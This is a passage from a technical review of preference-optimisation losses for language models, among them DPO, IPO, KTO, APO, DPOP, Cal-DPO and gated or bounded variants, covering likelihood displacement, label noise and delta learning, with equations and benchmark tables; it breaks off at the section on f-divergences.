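Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model, even if the preferred response is no better than what the model already produces and SFT on it would make the model worse.

The paper's simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at 6.1. The model learned to add more headings without any limit, as one would expect from a loss that sets no target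 for the preferred response.

General ability shows the same pattern, but much more weakly. The table gives average benchmark scores, which are comparable only within a row because *Olmo 3* uses different benchmarks.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | SFT on preferred | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback, restricted to weaker models' responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
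| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | its own responses over those of a 3B Llama | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B (development version) | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The gains in the first two rows are small, and the damage from SFT is more striking. Geng and colleagues got a larger gain with the Tulu 3 SFT model. Training it to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tulu 3 preference data, which was built using far stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

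A version of the hypothesis has also been proved for logistic regression. In this setting, each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Subtracting a bad teacher's direction from a slightly less bad teacher's gives a vector that points partly towards the ideal. If the space has many dimensions, the errors left in this vector are mostly unrelated to the student's own, so the student improves, provided that training stops in time. The proof uses a simplified loss whose push on the student never fades, whereas the push from DPO's loss does.

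### What Olmo 3 adds

The Olmo 3 recipe applies this idea to long reasoning traces. Its developers filter the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, on the grounds that a wrong rejected response may make the contrast more useful. They also tune the dataset size, because they found that DPO works best if it stops early.

However, Olmo 3 is a poor example of weak data, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, 13 points above the model in training. The developers conjecture that its responses were still weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. The result does show that DPO can improve a model using responses that are no longer useful for SFT. The gains were uneven, though, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

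The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's preference data for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. At first, DPO made this model worse than its SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had not done so with a dense model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across subnetworks, DPO improved the model's response quality and preserved its reasoning. Preference pairs that work well for one architecture can therefore fail on another for reasons unrelated to the responses.

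### Do the two findings conflict?

Both groups started from the Tulu 3 SFT model and measured similar AlpacaEval 2 scores for it before DPO (12.7 and 12.2), so their results can be roughly compared. Training on the best/worst pairs raised the score to 36.5. Training on pairs from the two small Qwen models raised it to 36.1, although the model that wrote the preferred responses scores only 17.8 itself. The quality of the preferred responses therefore does not limit the trained model in the way Pan and colleagues suggest.

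Geng and colleagues then varied quality and gap together by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes in all 21 combinations. Performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point quality scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred responses also mattered, but only up to about the level of the model being trained. When the preferred responses came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than that model, the average rose by only 2.1 points.

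This could reconcile the two studies. The low and medium responses in the first study may be worse than the Tulu 3 model's own, in the range where preferred quality still matters, and most of the quality gaps between its preferred and rejected responses may already be too wide for further widening to help. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two groups scored quality on different scales. The anchored losses in the next section (APO) build on a similar distinction, with one version for preferred responses that are better than the model's own and another for those that are worse.

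Two of the 21 datasets made the student model worse. They paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter ones, and both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect this happened because the loss function lowered the likelihood of rejected responses that were much better than the student's own. The small gap between the paired responses may also have contributed, since nearly identical pairs are prone to displacement. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this, because it assumes a model that can fit any distribution.

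Neither study controls for how likely the responses were under the model being trained. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter model's responses with a 72-billion-parameter model's changes their quality, but probably also how much they differ from what the model being trained would write.

### Pushing down the model's own poor responses

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods that make some responses less likely, such as DPO, IPO and PPO, with SFT-like methods, which only make good responses more likely. The first group generally did better, especially when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. They argue that the first group can quickly concentrate probability on some of the good responses, whereas SFT-like methods spread it across all of them.

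One study used artificial rewards based on response length to test whether fresh on-policy samples help. In one task, shorter responses earned more, so the best responses were rare under the reference model, and PPO learned faster when it updated on recent samples. In another task, responses close to the average length of 203 earned the most, and fresh samples made little difference. Fresh samples helped even more when most of the preference data had unusually short responses, unlike those of the reference model. These runs used reinforcement learning against a reward model rather than DPO, and the realistic version of the experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

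Pan and colleagues provide a partial later test with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. They mixed on-policy rejected responses into an offline dataset:

| Preferred responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| high quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| high quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
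| low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

With good preferred responses, a 10% share of on-policy data added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2.9 points from lowering every rejected response from high to worst quality. On this benchmark, then, whether the model itself would write the rejected response matters more than how bad that response is. This agrees with the 2024 finding, but doubling the share to 20% added nothing more, TruthfulQA scores fell, and the benefit was much smaller with poor preferred responses.

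### One unlucky label

A response can also gain too much influence because it appears in too few comparisons. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) classify two such errors as reward hacking. In a Type I error, a poor response wins by chance, and training makes it too likely. In a Type II error, a good response loses by chance, and training makes it too unlikely.

Take a prompt with three possible responses, called good, fair and poor, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset holds 99 comparisons of good with fair, of which good wins 62, about what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It also holds a single comparison of good with poor. The poor response has a 27% chance of winning it. With β and τ both at 1, the losses have these minima:

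| Policy | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true rewards | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DPO, good wins the single comparison | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| DPO, poor wins the single comparison | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| IPO, poor wins the single comparison | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

If a poor response appears in only one of 100 comparisons and that comparison is mislabelled, DPO gives the response all of the probability instead of none. The other 99 comparisons can't correct the error because they don't include that response. Changing β doesn't help, since DPO's ideal margin is infinite when a response wins every comparison it appears in. IPO's finite target reduces the effect, but the poor response still ranks highest.

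Training takes a while to reach these end points. If each response has its own adjustable score, gradient descent with a step size of 1 nearly fits the 99 common comparisons within ten passes over the data, but the poor response overtakes the good one only after about 30 passes. Stopping early therefore helps prevent this, which may be one reason a single epoch of DPO usually works.

In an example of a Type II error, the reference model already favours the good response, with probabilities of 0.80 for good, 0.15 for fair and 0.05 for poor. The data contain 99 comparisons of fair with poor, of which fair wins 62, and one comparison of good with fair, which good had a 38% chance of losing and does lose. Minimising the DPO loss on these data reduces the good response's probability to zero and the model's average reward from 0.88 to 0.42. IPO with τ = 1 would give the good response a probability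 of 0.71.

Infinite margins make this example extreme, but Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the problem also occurs with finite margins. They restrict the policy so that no response can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, and construct cases with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, DPO, IPO and SimPO have at least a 10% chance of ending more than 0.15 below the best achievable average reward. In the Type II case, the initial model is already the best policy, and training has at least a 10% chance of lowering its average reward by more than 0.1. Adding an SFT term to DPO does not prevent the Type II error, because that term raises the probability of only those responses labelled as preferred.

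When the dataset has one pair per prompt, almost every individual response is rare, but a language model also learns from similar responses to other prompts. Rarity is therefore a danger for kinds of response that hardly appear anywhere in the dataset, such as unusual formats or rare types of refusal.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, changes the objective and also adjusts labels during training so that the gradient from untrustworthy pairs shrinks. They report that the two changes together improve on DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.

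### Label noise that averages out

Wrong labels do much less harm when the data contain many comparisons of the same kind. Suppose that 90% of judges prefer one kind of response to another, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The preferred kind still wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The reward difference that fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the preferred kind still has the higher reward.

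Geng and colleagues paired responses from small Qwen models and labelled the larger model's response as preferred in every pair, without checking. These labels matched GPT-4o's in only 80.5% of pairs, but training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average score (62.9) than training on the unchecked ones (63.4).

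## Losses that hold up the preferred response

Better data can reduce likelihood displacement, but developers often have to work with a fixed dataset. They can instead add an anchor term to the loss, which ties the log-ratio or probability of a single response to a level set for that response alone.

### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest anchor is the SFT loss on the preferred response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained with

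$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

and set α to 1 and β to 0.1. The added term leaves the push on the rejected response unchanged and raises the coefficient of the preferred one from $\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha/|y_w|$. For a preferred response of 200 tokens, the addition is 0.005. The last column shows what happens if the likelihood term is a plain sum over tokens, without the division by length.

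| Gap between log-ratios | DPO pair weight | Within-pair weight, likelihood per token | Within-pair weight, summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 1.4 | 85 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 8.5 | about 1,500 |

In the per-token version, most of the gradient comes from the DPO term early on and from the likelihood term later, as the pair weight shrinks. The preferred response can therefore still lose probability at first. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), the preferred response stops losing probability only once the within-pair weight exceeds 2, which in this version happens at a gap of about 29.

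Pang and colleagues tested the loss on GSM8K with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. The model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that didn't. These are the test scores after one round of training:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 55.6% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
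| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |

In the fourth row, training on the preferred solutions before DPO did not help, so the likelihood term has to act during preference training. This fits the log-probabilities, since the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially after SFT, and more likely with the added term. The problem with SFT alone was that it raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones. When Pang and colleagues repeated the procedure with new solutions from the updated model, accuracy reached 81.6% after four rounds, although the last round added only 0.5 points.

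This anchor suits mathematics particularly well because a solution with the right final answer is usually worth imitating. In a chat dataset, the preferred response may only be the better of two poor ones.

The combined loss is often called RPO, but the R stands for "reasoning" in the work of Pang and colleagues and for "regularized" in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), which derives a similar loss from theory. The latter paper proves that its algorithm converges if the data cover enough of the relevant responses, and reports consistent gains over DPO. The added term still does not prevent Rashidinejad and Tian's Type II errors, in which a good response loses by chance.

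The likelihood term has become a common addition. *AIPO* (2024) cites Meta's Llama 3 as a precedent, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a setting for the TRL training library that adds the DPO and SFT losses with equal weights. *TELLER* (2026), a method for linking table cells to entities, combines the term with length-normalised log-ratios and new rejected responses in every round. *AIPO* also gives a reason for caution about the usual motivation for the term, because its underlying loss, α-DPO, improved the model's performance while the log-probabilities of both responses fell. *AIPO* added the likelihood term as a precaution against rapid changes in the output distribution.

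### When the likelihood term dominates

*Rethinking DPO* argues that α is hard to set. If α is too small, the loss behaves like DPO, and if it is large enough to fix the problem, the likelihood term dominates and pulls the model away from the reference. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the likelihood term contributes at least ten times as much as DPO does to the preferred response's coefficient, by the paper's calculation.

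That calculation uses the summed likelihood. In Pang and colleagues' per-token version, the likelihood term instead starts at a tenth of DPO's contribution for a 200-token response. The criticism still holds for long runs, because DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's coefficient stays constant. Training therefore eventually becomes SFT on the preferred responses.

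*Rethinking DPO* shows this end state in an experiment that trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. With the likelihood term, the probability of the preferred responses approached 100%, and the model ended up almost as far from the reference as under plain DPO (a KL divergence of 347 compared with 372). When asked to solve $x^2+3=12$, it produced a long string of meaningless fractions. But the DPO model also got stuck in a loop, and hardly anyone trains for 100 epochs. In the paper's ordinary runs of one to three epochs, the likelihood term did not cause this damage.

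### DPOP's penalty below the reference level

A likelihood term pushes the preferred response up whether or not it has lost probability. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the response has become less likely than under the reference model. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_w)\big]\Big)$$

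While $\rho_w$ is positive, this loss is exactly DPO. Once $\rho_w$ turns negative, the within-pair weight on the preferred response jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$, which is 6 at the original setting of λ = 5. The pair weight also rises, because the penalty reduces the term inside σ.

According to *Rethinking DPO*, DPOP keeps DPO's basic fault, because its loss still goes to zero when the rejected response's probability does, at any fixed nonzero probability of the preferred response. This is true of the minimum, but the penalty means the rejected response's probability has to fall much further to bring the loss close to it. With λ at 5 and a preferred log-ratio of -5, the rejected log-ratio has to fall to -30 to bring the term inside σ back to zero, compared with -5 under DPO.

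In the paper's toy network with four prompts, DPOP stopped the probability of the preferred responses from falling but barely raised it, as one would expect from a floor at the reference level. Some responses outside the training pairs gained probability. In the 100-epoch run with the Qwen model, however, DPOP raised the probability of the preferred responses and stayed closer to the reference than DPO or the likelihood term did.

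The benchmark scores don't settle which anchor is better:

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |

Each score comes from a single run at the best of several settings. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a standard error of almost 2 points from the choice of prompts alone. Bounded-DPO, the paper's own method, scored highest in all three columns. It limits how strongly training pushes down the rejected response's probability.

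### ORPO: fine-tuning with a small penalty

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from SFT instead of DPO. When they fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses only, the rejected responses became more likely as well, because SFT has no direct penalty for them. ORPO adds one, and it trains the pretrained model in a single stage without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log P_w-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_w/(1-P_w)}{P_l/(1-P_l)}\right)$$

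$P_w$ and $P_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the two responses, and $P/(1-P)$ is the odds. The SFT term favours a high probability for the preferred response, and λ sets the strength of the comparison. Hong and colleagues used λ values of 0.1 to 0.25.

When λ is 0.1, $P_w$ is 0.5 and $P_l$ is 0.4, ORPO gives the average log-probability of the preferred response a coefficient of 1.08, including 1 from SFT. The rejected response has a coefficient of 0.067. ORPO therefore pushes the preferred response up about 16 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, which makes it SFT with a mild correction. The comparison term multiplies each response's gradient by $1/(1-P)$, which is 1.1 at a probability of 0.1 and 2 at 0.5. This factor amplifies the gradient more when the probability is high, although Hong and colleagues state that it does so when the probability is low.

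ORPO gave the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 a win rate of 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.78% for SFT followed by DPO. The DPO baseline was probably weak, since the same recipe applied to Llama-2 7B produced text that the researchers could not evaluate. The results on Mistral 7B were closer. ORPO scored 11.33% with one version of UltraFeedback, and Zephyr β, a public model trained with SFT and DPO on somewhat different data, scored 10.99%. Both figures have standard errors of nearly 1 point. ORPO has the advantage of needing one fewer training stage and no reference model, but these results do not show that the anchor produces better models than a well-tuned DPO run.

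### Cal-DPO: a target for each log-ratio

IPO sets a target for the gap between the log-ratios and leaves their individual levels open. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a target for each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cal\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β at 0.1, Cal-DPO's targets for the preferred and rejected log-ratios are +5 and -5. At the start of training, each response has a coefficient of 10.5, of which 10 comes from its squared term and 0.5 from the pairwise term, so Cal-DPO is close to a pointwise loss. The squared terms push the preferred log-ratio up when it is below +5 and the rejected one up when it drops below -5. The self-play method SPPO uses similar targets.

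Xiao and colleagues call this calibration, because they want each log-ratio to equal the response's true reward divided by β. But the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO has a log-ratio of $r/\beta-\log Z(x)$, and their definition leaves out the second term, which makes the probabilities sum to one. A log-ratio of +5 makes a response about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model. If good answers make up 5% of that model's output, they cannot all reach +5, because their total probability would be 740%. A model can still reach the target for particular training responses, because each is extremely unlikely to begin with. The targets are better understood as a way to stop drift than as estimates of true rewards.

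In training runs on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell below zero under DPO and stayed positive under Cal-DPO. GSM8K accuracy was 28.1% for the SFT model, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. That comparison left out the two closest alternatives, DPOP and DPO with a likelihood term. Xiao and colleagues included them in tests on summarisation (TL;DR) and dialogue (Anthropic-HH) with Pythia 2.8B, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 judged the outputs against those of the SFT model and against the dataset's preferred responses, and the table gives the average win rates.

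| Loss | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| DPOP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| CPO | 66.0% | 67.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5% | 69.1% |

Here the likelihood term made DPO worse, whereas it improved DPO on GSM8K in the work of Pang and colleagues. This could be because imitating the preferred responses helps less if they aren't reliably good. That can't be the full explanation, because CPO also has a likelihood term on the preferred response and beat DPO on both datasets.

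### KTO: good and bad examples without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops the pairs altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, need only a label for each response that marks it as desirable or undesirable. They took the idea from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles, in which people measure gains and losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. The original formula for this was numerically unstable in training, so they replaced it with the logistic function. As *SLIME* (2026) writes it, the loss for a single response with log-ratio ρ is

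$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. KTO pushes every desirable response up and every undesirable one down, with a coefficient of

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u),\qquad u=\beta(\rho-z_0)$$

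This coefficient is largest when ρ equals the reference point $z_0$ and shrinks as ρ moves away in either direction. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, it falls from 0.025 at the reference point to 0.0007 at a distance of 50, so a desirable response that has fallen 50 below the reference point gets almost no upward push. DPO, by contrast, gives a badly misranked pair close to the maximum weight. The small coefficient is useful when the response is mislabelled, but it prevents the needed correction when the label is right.

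KTO's desirable and undesirable responses are not paired, so their balance depends on the number of examples of each as well as on $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, equal weights would make the total downward push about ten times as strong as the upward push at the start. Setting $\lambda_D$ to ten times $\lambda_U$ restores the balance. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. They also report that it matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters when they split the same pairs into single examples. A simpler baseline, an offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 and -1, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. This suggests that the pair format is less important than DPO's derivation implies. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*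 (2025) has since applied KTO to diffusion language models.

A response's label determines whether the loss directly raises or lowers its probability. But the gradient from an undesirable response can still lower the probability of a similar desirable one, as it can within a DPO pair.

### APO: when the preferred response should fall

All the anchors so far rest on the assumption that the preferred response should become more probable. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that this depends on the model. If a dataset's preferred responses would score 8 out of 10 and its rejected ones 6, a model that usually scores 9 gets worse by imitating either. They estimate that about 80% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

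Anchored preference optimisation (APO) therefore has two forms. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero is for data that are better than the model's own output. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Apart from a constant, it is identical to KTO on pairs if $z_0$ is zero and both λ weights are 1. APO-down is for data that are worse than the model's output. Its first term lowers the probability of the preferred response and its second widens the margin, so both probabilities fall but the rejected response's falls further. The model can then learn from the difference between the responses without imitating either. Geng and colleagues later showed how much a model can gain from such a difference, although they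 used the ordinary DPO loss.

At the first training step, the two terms of APO-down cancel exactly for the preferred response, so the loss directly pushes only on the rejected one. It starts to push the preferred response down as the margin between the two grows.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with each of five training objectives, and the APO losses performed best on every dataset. Their best result came from pairs in which the preferred response was GPT-4-turbo's light revision of the model's own answer. Training on 32,000 such pairs raised the score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65% and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. They credit most of this gain to the revised pairs and less to the loss.

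The two responses in a lightly revised pair share much of their wording. Work by Razin and colleagues and by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues gives reason to worry about this overlap, so an anchor on the preferred response is a sensible precaution.

### The same pairs under five losses

DPO and IPO give the same treatment to the two earlier example pairs that have a gap of 10. The next table shows the direct push that each of five anchored losses exerts on the preferred and rejected log-probabilities in both pairs, with β at 0.1. A plus sign means an upward push.

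| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and -8 | Log-ratios -5 and -15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with likelihood term (α = 1, 200 tokens) | +0.032 / -0.027 | +0.032 / -0.027 |
| DPOP (λ = 5) | +0.027 / -0.027 | +0.491 / -0.082 |
| Cal-DPO | +6.0 / +6.0 | +20.0 / +20.0 |
| APO-zero | +0.025 / -0.021 | +0.024 / -0.015 |
| APO-down | -0.005 / -0.020 | -0.004 / -0.020 |

Sizes can be compared only within a row. DPOP reacts most clearly when the preferred response loses probability. The likelihood term adds the same push in both cases, so its effect comes from pushing steadily. Cal-DPO is the only loss here that raises the probability of a rejected response when it has fallen too far.

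### An anchored run that still lost accuracy

An anchor can hold up the likelihood of the preferred responses in the training data and still leave the model worse at other tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured this on Qwen3.5-4B, a much newer model than those above. The loss combined length-normalised DPO (β = 0.5) with a per-token likelihood term (weight 0.5). Training adjusted only 0.034% of the parameters, through small add-on matrices (LoRA), and ran for 180 steps with each of eight random seeds.

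The 647 preference pairs were about company filings. Most contrasted a detailed answer with a shortened version that lacked the numbers and dates, and the rest contrasted a correct tool call with one that named the wrong tool. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each and fixed the criterion in advance. A task counted as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change in accuracy lay entirely within 5 points of zero, and the results for at least seven of the eight seeds did too.

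| Task | Before | After | Change in points | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | -0.55 | yes |
| Writing a tool call in JSON | 98.75% | 95.23% | -3.52 | not shown |
| Routing a query to one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | -30.16 | no |

The anchor had its intended immediate effect of holding up the preferred responses, whose average log-ratio per token ended at +0.05, almost where it began. The average for the rejected responses fell to about -14, which means their typical token became about a million times less likely. This drop accounted for over 96% of the margin.

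This happened even though the loss favoured the preferred side. The coefficient on the preferred response's average log-probability per token was three times that on the rejected response's at the start, and 22 times at a margin of 3. The likely reason is that four epochs of SFT on similar material had already left the preferred responses' log-probability little room to rise.

The correct answers to the test questions had no anchor, and their log-probability per token fell on all three tasks, by 0.15 on extraction, 1.04 on JSON calls and 1.47 on routing. On the routing task, the model began to invent labels in the style of the real ones, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These invalid outputs peaked at 20% at a margin of about 3 and then declined to 11%, but wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Midway through training, measured extraction accuracy was 62% with strict text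 matching and 99% with a scorer that accepted "1" for "Item 1".

Yuan ran no control without the likelihood term, so the study can't show whether that term reduced the damage, had no effect or added to it. The study covers one small model and synthetic pairs that are easy to tell apart, and three tasks are too few to explain why routing suffered most. The margin also depends on numerical precision. It was about 7 in the 4-bit format that Yuan used for training and about 3 when he attached the same add-on matrices to the unquantised model. Measured on the unquantised model, the likelihood of the preferred responses dipped midway through training and then recovered.

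The pre-registration is weaker than a standard one because it relies on dated entries in Yuan's own repository, which became public only on 18 October 2026. He had also seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds. The other six seeds gave nearly the same changes (-0.21, -3.33 and -32.50 points), so the large loss on routing does not depend on the pilot seeds.

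## Losses that limit the push on the rejected response

A loss can reduce the push on the rejected response instead of adding to the push on the preferred one. The choice doesn't affect the direction of a single update, because halving the rejected response's coefficient gives the same within-pair weight as doubling the preferred response's. It matters later in training, when the rejected response has become very unlikely and pushing it down further mainly moves probability between other outputs (the squeezing effect).

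### A factor below one

DPO-Shift, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ below 1. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, use it as a baseline. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_w-f\rho_l]\big)$$

The factor $f$ can be constant or follow a schedule, but at any moment it is the same for every pair. The within-pair weight is $1/f$. Flex-DPO is the same loss with $f=0.8$.

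A single factor $f$ rarely suits all pairs. In the earlier example with gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1), one step changes the preferred log-probability by $1-2f$ and the rejected one by $2-5f$. The preferred log-probability rises and the rejected one falls only if $f$ is between 0.4 and 0.5, and this range will be different for another pair.

The factor also slightly penalises equal drops in both log-ratios. If both drop by 10, the DPO loss stays the same, but with $f=0.8$ the term in square brackets drops by 2 and the loss rises.

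### A bounded rejected term

Bounded-DPO, the method from *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. In terms of log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_w-\log(\lambda e^{\rho_l}+1-\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives DPO. At the recommended λ of 0.5, the logarithm can't fall below -0.69, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. With β at 0.1, making that response less likely can therefore add at most 0.07 to the term inside σ, and after that the loss can fall further only if the preferred response becomes more likely.

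The push on the rejected response fades very early:

| Rejected log-ratio | Logarithm in the loss | Within-pair weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| -2 | -0.57 | 8 |
| -5 | -0.69 | 149 |
| -10 | -0.69 | about 22,000 |

For a 200-token response, a log-ratio of -5 means that the typical token has become only 2.5% less likely. On long responses, Bounded-DPO therefore soon comes close to SFT on the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely. Raising λ has a limited effect on this, since even at λ = 0.99 the logarithm cannot fall below -4.6.

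*Rethinking DPO* proves that the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, which is half at the recommended $\lambda = 1/2$. The proof assumes a single pair whose loss never rises. In a real dataset, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the bound can fail for those pairs.

### A gate for responses that are already unlikely

Mouiche and Bahi argue that the push on rejected responses is harmful only once those responses are improbable. Their method, Gate-DPO, gives every pair its own factor:

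$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_w-g\,\rho_l]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

The sequence-level version sets $s$ to the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The token-level version uses their 10th percentile, which picks up a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide. The optimiser treats $g$ as a constant at each step, so training can't lower the loss by changing the gate. The default α is 50, and the threshold τ is 0.10 for the sequence-level gate and 0.005 for the token-level one.

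| Version | Value of $s$ | Gate $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| sequence-level | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| sequence-level | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| sequence-level | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| sequence-level | near 0 | 0.007 |
| token-level | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| token-level | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| token-level | near 0 | 0.44 |

The gate depends on the rejected response's current probability, not on how far that probability has fallen during training. A rejected response from another model may start with a low probability and so get only a weak push from the first step, the case that worried Ren and Sutherland most.

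Gating also slows the decline of the pair weight, because shrinking the rejected term keeps the value inside σ smaller. The upward push on the preferred response therefore lasts longer. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the average pair weight on held-out pairs fell by 43.5% under DPO and by 24.8% with the sequence-level gate.

ACPO, a 2026 method for models that process images and text, also scales the rejected reward down as training proceeds, to counter likelihood displacement. According to Mouiche and Bahi, the scaling factor depends on the example's complexity and on a target rather than on the rejected response's current probability.

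### A different divergence penalty

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),\qquad f(1)=0$$

KL is the case $f(t)=t\log t$. With $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the two probability ratios, the resulting preference loss is

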